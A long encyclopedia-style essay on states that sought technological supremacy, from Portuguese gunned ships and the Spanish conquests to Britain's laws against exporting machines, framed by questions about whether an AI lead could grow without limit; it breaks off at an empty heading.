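# States that sought technological supremacy and global dominance, from the gunpowder empires and Britain to artificial intelligence

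## What technological supremacy and global dominance mean

Technological supremacy is a lead over every other state in the technologies that matter most for wealth or war. Global dominance is power over most of the world, which a state may hold by ruling other peoples, by coercing them, or by controlling things they cannot do without. Since about 1400 a handful of states have had a large technological lead and tried to turn it into power far beyond their borders. Nineteenth-century Britain is the best-known case. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands came before it, and Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States came after.

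It is an open question how far these cases generalise. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick revisits his earlier book's argument that steam engines, better firearms and medical advances made the European conquests of the nineteenth century possible. He asks whether technology also explains other conquests, or whether that century was a fluke. The same doubt applies to reasoning from the British Empire to artificial intelligence (AI).

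Headrick uses "technology" broadly to mean all the ways people use materials and energy to do more than their bodies can. He includes the skills and systems that make a tool useful, so playing the violin counts but singing, which uses only the body, doesn't. By this definition, a state that captures rifles may still lack much of the technology, including the factories, the gunsmiths and the drill.

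A technological lead is the distance between one state's technology and that of its nearest rival. It can be measured in the years the rival would need to do the same thing, or in the knowledge the rival lacks. Leads shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology from where it was invented to other users, industries and countries. Scholars disagree about which technologies matter most. Some look for the leading sector, a new, fast-growing industry built on a recent invention, as cotton textiles once were. Others look for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and come to be used across most of the economy.

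A state with a technological lead doesn't have to use it for conquest. Headrick points out that the owners of a technology can share it, withhold it or use it against people who lack it, though he thinks they are strongly tempted to coerce others.

### Empire, hegemony and world domination

The political scientist Michael Doyle defines an empire as a relationship in which one state controls what another society does at home as well as abroad, in a passage that Postcolonial Brittany reprints. Wikisum's notes on his 1986 book *Empires* add that the control may be formal or informal. Formal empire is easier to recognise because a governor, a garrison and a tax collector take orders from a foreign capital.

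A hegemon leaves other governments in place and sets the main rules under which they deal with one another. The encyclopedia entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* distinguishes hegemony from empire by this lack of formal control, though informal empire is hard to classify, and no definition quite removes the problem. In *Hegemons, empires, and their elites*, the sociologist Richard Lachmann argues that a hegemon must be more than the leading power. It must have built its advantage into finance, trade, production and alliances, so that the system's normal operation keeps it ahead. He counts three hegemons, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. All three also had empires, though the American one was small, and the Dutch set rules only for the smaller capitalist world of their day. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, treats the United States just after the Second World War as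 the textbook case of hegemony.

World domination is a much stronger condition. It would mean that no other state could refuse the dominant state's important orders, and no state has ever had that much power.

Empires and hegemonies have existed because they require less power than world domination. An empire needs superiority only over the society it rules, which is why Doyle insists on explaining the weakness of the conquered as well as the strength of the conqueror. A hegemon needs fewer garrisons if other states find its rules tolerable or need something from it. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane connects Europe's deference to Washington with a belief that Europeans needed American protection against the Soviet Union, and notes that the deference faded as the belief did. A would-be world ruler, by contrast, has to defeat every strong state and then hold down every population at the same time.

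Distance was the oldest obstacle to global dominance. Lachmann notes that the pack animals of ancient armies ate more in a week than they could carry, so armies lived off the farms they passed, and Rome's expansion stopped at thin woodland and desert. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that oceans make it very hard for modern states to subdue a distant great power, and that nationalism makes even a minor country hard to occupy. He concludes that a great power can at best dominate its own region. By his count, only the United States has done so in modern times, while Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tried and failed.

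They failed partly because of balancing, in which weaker states arm or ally against the strongest one. Lachmann agrees that coalitions beat Napoleon and Hitler, but asks why the two chose a path so likely to provoke one. He answers that a single military or party elite ran each regime and had no sizeable overseas empire to build on, so it pursued conquest in Europe instead of commercial power beyond it. He presents much of this as hypothesis and leaves the evidence to a later book.

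Mearsheimer and Lachmann disagree about global hegemony mostly because they define "hegemon" differently. Mearsheimer means the only great power in the system, a position close to world domination, and he denies that any state can achieve it globally. Lachmann means the state that sets the rules, and he lists three global examples.

The European states together came closer to world domination than any other power on record. By one estimate that Headrick cites, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. But they were divided among several governments, which competed for the land and went to war with each other in 1914.

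### Three routes from a lead to power

**Conquest** is the obvious route. A state with better ships, guns or medicine defeats people who lack them and takes their land or forces them to obey. But control can be hard to keep after the battle is won. Headrick ends his survey with the paradox that greater power over nature doesn't reliably bring power over people. Since 1945, insurgents have repeatedly beaten states that controlled the air.

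**Control of something others depend on** gives a country power over them without occupation. If everyone else relies on one country's machines, shipping lanes or payment system, that country can charge for access or cut it off. Semiconductors are a current example. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), no country could make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output in the short term, because the essential steps take place in different countries. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips. This kind of power is easy to use, but each use gives the countries affected a reason to build their own supply.

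**Growing faster than everyone else** is the quietest route, and the slowest at ordinary growth rates. Suppose two economies start equal, and one grows at 3 percent a year and the other at 1 percent. After about 35 years, the faster one is twice the size of the slower. If both grow at the same rate, their relative size never changes, however rich they become. Forethought gives the example of American output at eight times British output; with equal growth, the ratio is still eight a century later. Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, would change this. If two economies follow the same superexponential path, the larger one is further along it and so grows faster, and the gap widens without limit. Catch-up growth, the fast growth of countries that adopt technologies others have already developed, narrows the gap. Japan and China both grew much faster than the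 United States this way.

A state can combine the routes, and fast growth has usually paid for the ships and guns. The distinction still matters because rivals respond to each route differently. They form an alliance within months of an invasion, but may take a generation to become alarmed by a growth rate two percentage points above their own.

### Measuring power

Historians usually compare states by their share of world output, their share of world manufacturing, their output per person, the territory they rule and the strength of their navies. A state can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a state called Plainland has 200 million people, mostly farmers, who each produce 500 dollars' worth of goods a year, while another called Portland has 20 million people who each produce 3,000 dollars' worth. Plainland has the larger total output, at 100 billion dollars to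 Portland's 60 billion, even though its output per person is only a sixth of Portland's.

| Measure | Plainland | Portland | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100 billion | $60 billion | Plainland |
| Manufacturing output | $10 billion | $30 billion | Portland |
| Output per person | $500 | $3,000 | Portland |
| Territory | 5 million km² | 0.3 million km² | Plainland |
| Warships | 20 | 100 | Portland |

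Plainland looks like the greater power by total output or territory, but Portland is stronger at sea. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead, and proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. For a crude version of this calculation, suppose it costs 400 dollars a year to keep each person alive. Plainland then has 20 billion dollars left over for armies, roads and inventions, while Portland, despite its smaller economy, has 52 billion, more than twice as much.

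The same confusion arises with real countries. A chart in Forethought's essay puts output per person in 2022 at around 52,000 dollars in the United States and 19,000 in China. China has more than four times as many people, so its total output is larger on those figures. Yet the same essay calls the United States the world's biggest economy, with about a quarter of world output. Both rankings are common, and the difference usually comes from how currencies are converted. The United States ranks first at market exchange rates, but China does after a correction for its lower prices.

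Mistakes of this kind have misled scholars in whole debates. In the 1970s they argued about what would follow from the decline of American hegemony. According to *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, a survey of that literature, both sides had the facts wrong and American hegemony was not declining. Keohane, however, had found the United States less dominant in material resources than in the 1950s and early 1960s. Both claims may be right, because a state can lose some of its share of resources and still set the rules.

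None of the five measures shows a technological lead directly. Output per person probably comes closest, since it reflects how much people can produce in an hour of work, but a small country can be rich without posing a threat to other states. Territory is the worst guide because it counts desert and industrial land equally.

### Planned supremacy and private invention

Some states set out to be supreme, while others got ahead without planning to, because their merchants and engineers had invented things. The two are easy to confuse in hindsight, when every step looks planned.

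Mearsheimer thinks the United States sought dominance deliberately. In his account, it expanded to the Pacific through purchase, annexation and war in the seven decades after 1783, declared a policy in 1823 of keeping European powers out of the hemisphere, and later helped defeat each state that might have dominated Europe or Asia. A Pentagon planning document that reached the press in 1992 stated explicitly that the country should remain the only superpower. Mearsheimer's theory of international politics predicts that states behave this way, so his reading of early American motives deserves some caution, but the 1992 document is hard to interpret any other way.

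Mearsheimer, however, describes a plan for gaining position, and most of his evidence concerns land and rivals rather than technology. Headrick traces Western inventiveness to experiment, scientific research and the rewards of capitalism, and to competition among bankers, traders and adventurers as well as among kings. A government may therefore plan for dominance while others, pursuing their own aims, invent the technology.

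That division affects how long a lead lasts. An inventor or a firm usually profits by selling to anyone who will pay, including foreigners. Forethought argues that to keep AI technology at home, the US government would have to block sales by American companies that make the country richer. A government that owns the laboratory can keep a secret more easily, at least until a spy steals it or a foreign scientist works it out.

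### Why people now ask about AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI, and each better system helps develop the next one faster. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not its holder uses it.

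The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have given its owner control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the ruler might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

People ask about AI in particular because a lead in it might grow, whereas older technological leads shrank. Steam engines could not design better steam engines, and the supply of skilled people rose only as fast as families and schools could raise and train them. With AGI, Forethought argues, a country could turn output into more labour and use that labour to produce more output. If this feedback loop is strong enough, growth becomes superexponential and a modest lead becomes an enormous one, without the country going to war or breaking a treaty. Forethought calls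 its argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

### Four questions for every case

The answers to four questions determine whether the older cases are relevant to this. The same questions apply to a Portuguese fleet and a data centre.

Technological supremacy depends on how large a state's lead is and how long it lasts. A state may be decades ahead in one technology and level with its rivals in the rest. Its lead over the nearest rival matters more than its lead over the average one. For example, a gun that helps Britain intimidate an African kingdom may already be standard issue in the French army.

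A state might try to keep its technological lead by banning exports, swearing craftsmen to secrecy or buying up foreign patents. It might also do nothing, or sell its technology freely because that was more profitable. Where a state did try to keep its lead, it is useful to know how many years its efforts added to that lead.

A state's gains from technology are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that was happening. Headrick, for example, finds that tactics and organisation explain the British conquest of India better than weapons do.

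The usual explanations for the end of a state's dominance are diffusion, balancing, defeat, debt and trouble at home. Lachmann suspects that hegemony causes some of the trouble at home, because it enriches particular groups, especially financiers, who then take over parts of the state for their own benefit. The speed at which rivals can copy AI matters much more if copying ended most past leads than if war or bad government did.

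## Ships, guns and disease in the first European empires, 1400 to 1750

In 1400 no European state had a significant technological lead. Gunpowder had reached Europe from China. According to a review of his book in Connections, Headrick ranks the Polynesians first among the seafarers of the time. Some peoples on the coasts of Asia also built and navigated ships better than Europeans did. Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led huge fleets across the Indian Ocean. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) notes that these fleets apparently carried no firearms. China's Ming dynasty then stopped sending them. When Vasco da Gama reached India from Portugal in 1498, many merchants were trading across the Indian Ocean, but no navy controlled it.

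### Guns at sea, steel and horses on land

The Portuguese lead was limited to sailing ships strong enough to carry heavy guns and tactics suited to them. In 1500 the king of Portugal ordered Pedro Álvares Cabral, commander of the next fleet to India, to keep his distance from hostile ships and make them surrender with artillery alone. Two years later Vicente Sodré did much the same off the Malabar Coast of south-western India, with 18 ships against about 90. His caravels, small ships each carrying thirty men and four heavy guns below deck, sailed through the Indian fleet in single file, firing as they went. The crews reloaded from bags of pre-measured powder, turned, and sailed through again. The Indian ships had many guns, but these were too small to break a hull. Several Indian ships sank and the rest fled, while the Portuguese, who mostly stayed below deck, were almost unhurt.

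The Spaniards in the Americas needed ships' guns much less than the Portuguese did. They had steel swords, a few firearms and horses, which nobody there had seen before. Their opponents fought with wooden clubs and knives of obsidian, a volcanic glass. Spain's technological lead was far larger than Portugal's, and in metalworking alone it amounted to thousands of years. But Spain wasn't ahead in everything, since the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was bigger than any Spanish city.

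### Albuquerque's ports

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed the Portuguese possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, wanted the ports through which Asian trade had to pass and did not try to conquer India. In 1507, with seven ships and 500 men, he forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute, but he couldn't hold it and had to take it again in 1515. In January 1510 he and Fernando Coutinho attacked Calicut with about thirty vessels and 1,800 soldiers, but the defenders killed Coutinho and drove the rest back to their ships.

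Albuquerque captured Goa in March 1510 with 23 ships, lost it to a Muslim army two months later, and retook it for good in November, when he executed the Muslim defenders, according to EBSCO's *Afonso de Albuquerque*. Both sides used artillery. An Italian who took part reported that about 2,000 defenders died, nearly all of them "Turks" or renegade Christians, and that Venetians and Genoese were the largest groups among the Christians.

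Malacca, a bigger prize, lay on the strait between the Malay Peninsula and Sumatra. It had more than 100,000 people and no regular walls. Albuquerque left India in July 1511 with about 20 ships and demanded that the sultan pay for a Portuguese fortress in the city. When the sultan refused, Albuquerque bombarded the city, with 400 guns by one account, but Subrahmanyam and Parker record that this failed. The city fell when 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies stormed its wooden stockade. Marinha's *Tomada de Malaca, a 24 de Agosto de 1511*, a Portuguese navy page, attributes the local help to the Chinese and Hindu merchants' rivalry with the Gujarati merchants, who had been pressing the sultan not to cooperate with the Portuguese. Within a month the Portuguese had a timber fort full of cannon. They then pulled down houses and mosques and used the stones to build a permanent fort.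 Portugal held the city for 130 years, until the Dutch took it.

The ports of Malacca, Hormuz, Goa and Diu brought the Portuguese government in Asia a great deal of revenue. But the Portuguese never had enough of a military advantage in western India to take and control much land, as the historian Roger Lee de Jesus argues in a chapter reviewed in Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*.

Even the Portuguese lead in gunnery shrank within thirteen years. In 1500 Cabral bombarded Calicut without any serious reply. In March 1508, before Albuquerque took Goa, an Egyptian fleet with help from Gujarat and Kerala beat a Portuguese one at Chaul and sank the commander's ship with a large gun. Some historians treat Chaul as a fluke, because the Portuguese were short of powder that day and beat the same Egyptian force off Diu the following year. Subrahmanyam and Parker doubt it, because the Egyptians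 lost at Diu after their local allies deserted them, which had little to do with guns. By 1513 Albuquerque was telling the king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany, and complaining that his enemies' artillery and fortresses now resembled his own.

Knowledge of gunnery spread as gunners changed employers. Indian rulers hired Ottoman gunners and European deserters. Portugal could stop some ships at sea, but killing the renegades at Goa did not stop others from deserting, and the number of renegades in the region rose to perhaps 5,000 by 1600.

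### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro attacked much larger states with even fewer men. Writers on AI now cite them, along with Albuquerque, as models of a sudden takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Aztecs lived partly on tribute from conquered neighbours, many of whom hated them. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had failed to conquer, first fought Cortés and then joined him. He entered Tenochtitlan in November and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The following summer the inhabitants drove him out and killed several hundred Spaniards.

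Smallpox from the Spanish islands in the Caribbean then reached the city and killed Moctezuma's successor and much of the population. Cortés returned in May 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards, thirteen small gunboats for the lake around the city, and tens of thousands of allied warriors. Tenochtitlan fell on 13 August.

The causes of European conquest are hard to rank because most of them arrived on the same ships. The closest thing to a test is Cortés's defeat in the summer of 1520, when he already had steel, horses, cannon and several thousand Tlaxcalans. When he won a year later, he had many more allies, and Tenochtitlan had been through an epidemic. Smallpox killed Tlaxcalans as readily as Aztecs, however, and *Connections* criticises Headrick for overlooking the effect of disease on the Spaniards and their allies.

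An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa, the winner, had only just defeated his brother when Pizarro arrived with 168 men and 67 horses and seized him at Cajamarca in November 1532, in a surprise attack on a mostly unarmed escort. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, then took the Spanish side. Even so, an Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months in 1536 and 1537, and a small Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

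The same weapons were much less effective elsewhere in the Americas. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick contrasts these victories with the grasslands of North and South America, where some Indian peoples kept Europeans out. These peoples had no capital for an invader to capture, and they learned to ride horses.

### Where the same weapons fell short

While Cortés was besieging Tenochtitlan, the Ottoman sultan Süleyman was besieging Belgrade, then a Hungarian fortress, and the two cities fell about two weeks apart. The Ottomans had used cannon skilfully in sieges since at least the 1450s, and they kept up with European armies by fighting them often. In their war with the Habsburgs of Austria from 1593 to 1606 they adopted volley fire, in which one rank of musketeers shoots while the others reload, and Subrahmanyam and Parker mention research suggesting that they may have improved on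 the European version. Headrick lists the Ottomans, the Chinese and the Gulf Arabs as the powers that dealt Europeans serious setbacks in coastal waters and narrow seas.

The Portuguese reached sub-Saharan Africa decades before Cortés reached Mexico, with much the same equipment, but did not match his success. Headrick attributes this to disease, which helped the Spaniards in the Americas but hindered the Portuguese in Africa, where malaria and other fevers killed newcomers at a terrible rate. In the early 1570s Francisco Barreto led an expedition up the Zambezi towards the gold of the Mutapa kingdom, but fever killed many of his men and then Barreto himself. The Portuguese did conquer some territory in Angola, but Miguel Geraldes Rodrigues, in another chapter that Resenha Crítica reviews, finds that superior weapons and tactics were not decisive there.

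European states could not dominate China. Ming fleets defeated Portuguese squadrons off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, and the Portuguese settled at Macao in the 1550s because local officials let them. The Italian Jesuit Matteo Ricci wrote in 1584 that Chinese city walls lacked the geometric design of modern European ones, and he thought the empire might crumble under modest pressure. No European state put such pressure on China during his lifetime or for two centuries after his death.

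European guns helped the Manchus, a people from beyond China's north-eastern frontier, to conquer China. In a raid in 1629 they captured European guns and a Chinese crew who knew how to cast Portuguese-style artillery. Their leader, Hong Taiji, offered large rewards to anyone else with such skills, and within two years he had forty European-style guns with crews to work them. The Ming emperor had sent for guns and some 400 experts from Macao, but the merchants of Canton sabotaged the mission because they feared that he would reward the Portuguese with trading privileges. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and much of the rest of China soon afterwards.

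### The military revolution and its critics

In 1956 the historian Michael Roberts argued that a "military revolution" had transformed European warfare and government between 1560 and 1660. Geoffrey Parker later changed the dates, put more emphasis on fortresses, and extended the argument overseas. Kinkel (2019), in a review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, summarizes the argument that guns and new fortresses forced rulers to field larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies. Parker identifies four military changes: heavy bronze cannon that could break old walls, low geometric fortresses that could resist the cannon, ships with heavy guns, and volley fire.

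Of the four, the gunned ship is the most likely to have mattered in the Indian Ocean. Carlo Cipolla's *Guns, Sails, and Empires* (1965) made this its core argument, though it allowed that Europeans were far weaker on land. Sodré's battle supports the argument, as does Albuquerque's ability to choose which port to attack and when. But the guns failed at Malacca, and the stone fort that replaced the stockade there had old-style vertical walls, which were good enough against most local rulers.

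The military revolution thesis barely applies in the Americas. Subrahmanyam and Parker concede that the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru did not particularly need the revolution, since their enemies had neither steel nor guns. Volley fire also fits the thesis poorly, because the Japanese warlord Oda Nobunaga devised it in the 1560s, some twenty years before Europeans did, and used 3,000 gunners to devastating effect at Nagashino in 1575. In the last chapter of the book that Resenha Crítica reviews, the historian Tonio Andrade concludes that the revolution was global. He also reverses part of the causation, arguing that a state had to be centralised enough to keep a standing army before it could drill men to fire in volleys.

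In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) asks why Europeans improved gunpowder weapons more than the people who had them first. H-France notes that he finds disease and gunpowder insufficient explanations. Asians also had guns, and they had long been exposed to the same diseases. Competition alone is not enough either, according to the abstract of his paper *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*. He argues that European rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament, which drove them to keep spending on war and improving their weapons. Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) describes his model as a contest in which a ruler who spends more has better odds of winning.

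Suppose there are only two rulers. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military effort, and a unit of effort costs the first ruler *a* and the second *b*. When each makes his best choice given the other's, total effort is the prize divided by (*a* + *b*), and the first ruler wins with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). His expected gain is the prize multiplied by the square of that probability, minus the fixed cost of having an army.

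Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them a fixed 10 plus 1 for each unit of effort. Each spends 25 on effort and has an even chance of winning, so he expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Both therefore fight, and together they spend 50 on top of the fixed costs. If the second ruler is poor or disorganised and pays 4 for each unit, his chance of winning would fall to one in five. He would spend 16 on effort and expect 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, so he does not fight. The first ruler takes the prize unopposed, and neither has a reason to pay for better guns.

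China resembles the lopsided case because for long periods it had no neighbour of comparable strength. A dominant power comes to think it needn't work so hard to have superior weapons, according to New York Journal of Books' *Empires of the Weak*. Hoffman adds that China collected little tax and spent what it had on defence against nomads, which left less for a navy, according to EH.net's review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*. Japan is an even better example. Its warlords adopted and improved the gun within a few decades of its arrival in 1543, while they were fighting one another. After the Tokugawa family defeated its last rivals in 1615, it allowed each lord only one castle and steadily reduced gun production.

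Hoffman's theory explains Europe's lead by the eighteenth century better than it explains events in the sixteenth. Wars between France and Spain may have produced better cannon, but the Spanish conquest of the Incas did not depend on them.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks there was much less European superiority to explain. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that the defining features of the revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas. Pizarro had 168 men, not a mass army of drilled infantry. Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to deference towards powerful non-Western states. The publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, adds disease in the Americas and supremacy at sea, which Europeans won by default because the land empires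 were largely indifferent to maritime trade and war.

Macao is a good example of Portuguese deference. When the Portuguese stopped deferring at Hughli, in Bengal, the Mughals, who ruled most of India, besieged them there in 1632 and won. The Dutch also relied on local allies. When they displaced the Portuguese in Southeast Asia around 1600, Asian states allied with them beat Portuguese forces too, so superior technology alone is a poor explanation for Dutch success.

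The phrase "by default" is harder to accept. It fits the Mughals and, for much of the period, the Ming. But Egypt sent a fleet to India to fight the Portuguese, the Muslim merchants of Kerala defied them for years, and the sultan of Malacca owed his wealth to the sea. Albuquerque did not defer to any of them. Sharman's argument is strongest for the great land empires and weakest for the small maritime states, which were the ones Portugal attacked.

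He has more difficulty explaining India after 1750. StrategyPage complains that he dates European dominance to industrialization but does not properly explain how the British built a large territorial empire in India in the eighteenth century. Subrahmanyam and Parker offer an explanation, though it is brief for how much it covers. They argue that a slight advantage was enough against isolated societies, as long as only one European power was expanding in the area. European powers developed the further improvements that worked against Indian armies only when several of them began to compete overseas, mostly after 1650. The Portuguese of Albuquerque's time had no European rival in Asia to push them to make such improvements.

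## Britain's industrial lead and its laws against exporting machines, 1760 to 1850

Portugal's lead came from one way of fighting at sea, and its enemies had comparable guns within about thirteen years. From about 1760, Britain led its European neighbours as well as Asia in ordinary production, above all in cotton yarn, iron and steam power, for reasons historians still dispute. For almost 150 years Parliament tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, so Britain is a good test of whether a state can keep a technological lead by law.

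### The size of the lead

A person at a spinning wheel makes one thread at a time. Around 1764 James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin eight threads at once, and later many more. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame. It drew out the cotton between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the last, and a single water wheel could drive hundreds of spindles. Samuel Crompton combined the two machines in his mule of 1779. By a common estimate, an Indian spinner working by hand needed about 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while a worker at an automatic mule of the 1820s needed about 135. Even at ten times the hourly wage, the British worker's labour would have cost less than a thirtieth as much.

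British ironmasters smelted with coke, made from coal, while most of Europe still burned charcoal. Steam engines had pumped water out of British mines since 1712, and James Watt's engine, sold from 1776, did the same work with far less coal. Coal output roughly indicates how widely Britain used coke and steam engines. In the early 1820s, according to figures in the Modern History Sourcebook, Britain mined 17.7 million tonnes a year, France 1.1 million and Germany 1.2 million.

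Britain's share of world output nevertheless stayed small for a long time. The most widely used estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For manufacturing alone, most writers use figures from Paul Bairoch, also an economic historian. These figures appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and cover slightly different years.

| Percent of world total | Britain | China | India |
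|---|---|---|---|
| All output, 1700 | 3 | 22 | 24 |
| All output, 1820 | 5 | 33 | 16 |
| All output, 1870 | 9 | 17 | 12 |
| Manufacturing, 1750 | 1.9 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| Manufacturing, 1800 | 4.3 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Manufacturing, 1860 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| Manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9 | 12.5 | 2.8 |

Britain's share of the world's manufacturing was much larger than its share of all output because most of the world still farmed. By 1860, Britain had about a fortieth of the world's people but made roughly a fifth of its manufactured goods. In 1800, after thirty years of Arkwright's machines, its share was still barely above France's 4.2 percent, so manufacturing output did not yet show Britain's industrial lead.

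The early figures are partly guesswork, though the direction of change is much more reliable than any single number. No government measured national output in 1700, so Maddison multiplied population estimates by an assumed income per person. For China he assumed 600 dollars (in 1990 prices) in both 1700 and 1820. If the true figure for 1820 was 500 dollars, China's share of world output that year would be about 29 percent instead of 33. The Asian manufacturing figures for 1750 are at least as uncertain.

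China and India lost some of their share because Britain grew, but they also seem to have made less per person. Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, which Macmillan reprints, sets Britain in 1900 at 100. On this index, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 4 in 1860, India fell from 7 to 3, and Britain rose from 10 to 64. India had been a major exporter of textiles in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost that trade and much of its home market.

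### Fines, oaths and smugglers

Parliament began restricting the export of machines and skills well before Britain had much of an industrial lead. In 1696 it banned the export of frames used to knit silk stockings. In 1719 it passed *An act to prevent the inconveniencies arising from seducing artificers*, which made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. According to a book extract published by Grove Atlantic, the main worry was losing iron founders and watchmakers. Notices in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that a first offence carried a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Craftsmen already working abroad had to come home within six months of an official warning.

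An act of 1750 raised the penalty for a repeat offender to £1,000 for each worker enticed and two years in prison. It also set a fine of £200 for exporting tools of the wool and silk trades. Parliament added cotton and linen tools in 1774, metalworking in 1785, and papermaking, glass, pottery and leather in 1786. By then the ban covered models and plans as well as machines, and a ship's captain or customs officer who let them through was liable too. (Sources often disagree by a year about these dates, because an act took the date on which the parliamentary session began.)

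The laws were weakly enforced. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used the records of the Board of Trade, the department in charge of the policy, and concluded that it became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. Emigrants had to swear at the customs house that they were not skilled workers. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who wrote home from Boston in 1817, evidently got past the oath. When American customs officers asked how he had got away with his tools, he amused them by quoting a comic poem to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

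The government had few people abroad who could trace those who evaded its controls. A blog post about Jeremy's article, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, mentions one exception, a consul in Philadelphia who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them. The post, written with today's controls on computer chips in mind, emphasizes how little the British state could do. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports, and exporters could insure themselves against getting caught.

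Much of what is known about the smuggling comes from Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, a record of an 1841 House of Commons debate. The machine makers reported that smugglers charged 40 to 50 percent of the value of bulky machinery and 10 to 25 percent for small pieces, averaging about 25 percent for everything in a cotton mill. One exporter boasted of sending out 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth under the name of chaff cutters. Another told the Board of Trade, when it refused him a licence, that the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

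Customs officers had trouble telling banned machines from permitted ones, particularly when they arrived in pieces. If officers seized a part, hardly anyone except the owner wanted it, so he could buy it back for a nominal sum and ship it again. The ban therefore worked much like an export tax of about 25 percent, paid to smugglers rather than the government.

### Holker, Slater and the Cockerills

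France had been taking British technology for decades before cotton became important. John Holker was a Catholic from near Manchester and a Jacobite, a supporter of the exiled Stuart kings. He worked for the French government from the early 1750s, collecting samples and tools and recruiting English workmen, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. The publisher's summary of J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* confirms that France kept bringing in key workers despite the 1719 act. Holker's son brought a spinning jenny to France in 1771, about seven years after Hargreaves built the first one.

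Samuel Slater brought the design of the water frame to the United States from memory, without drawings or models. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, once Arkwright's partner, and had learned to run a mill and maintain its machines. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York as a farm labourer. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, had already bought American imitations of Arkwright's machines but couldn't make them work. Slater judged them useless and rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and in December 1790 he had 72 spindles turning at Pawtucket. Brown's failure suggests that Americans had more trouble finding someone who understood the machines than getting the machines themselves.

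William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, left for Russia in the 1790s and moved on to Sweden. In 1799 he reached Verviers, a wool town in what is now Belgium, where he built carding and spinning machines for local manufacturers. France had annexed the area and was at war with Britain, so he was equipping an enemy's factories. In 1817 his son John set up a works in a former bishops' palace at Seraing, near Liège, and soon made steam engines and iron there as well as textile machines. Belgium exported machinery worth £69,000 in 1834 and £236,000 in 1838, though speculation was unusually high in 1838.

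| Technology | In use in Britain | Working abroad | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steam engine (Thomas Newcomen's) | 1712 | Near Liège, about 1720 | About 8 |
| Spinning jenny | About 1764 | France, 1771 | About 7 |
| Water frame | 1769 | Ratingen, Germany, 1784 | About 15 |
| Water frame | 1769 | Pawtucket, United States, 1790 | 21 |
| Watt's engine, as a foreign copy | 1776 | Hettstedt, Prussia, 1785 | 9 |
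| Iron smelted with coke | 1709 | Le Creusot, France, 1785 | 76 |

These gaps don't closely match the export laws. Coke smelting took longest to spread, but Parliament had little to do with that. Charcoal was still cheap in much of Europe, and most British ironmasters waited half a century to switch. The jenny spread quickly, but it was a simple wooden machine and left Britain three years before Parliament banned the export of cotton tools. The water frame was slower, perhaps because of the 1774 act and perhaps because it needed a whole mill around it. Prussia's copy of Watt's engine worked badly until the Prussians hired a mechanic from England. The bans may have added a few years to Britain's lead in some machines, but evidence of a larger effect is hard to find.

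Other countries obtained British machines much sooner than they matched Britain's industrial output. Britain stood at 25 on Bairoch's index of industrial output per head in 1830. Interpolating between his dates suggests that Belgium reached that level in the 1850s, the United States in the 1860s, France in the 1870s and Germany around 1880. Britain therefore led them by 25 to 50 years, even though a determined foreigner could usually get a particular machine within 20. Foreign factories also needed cheap coal, good roads or canals, experienced managers and customers, which smugglers could not supply.

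### The arguments for repeal

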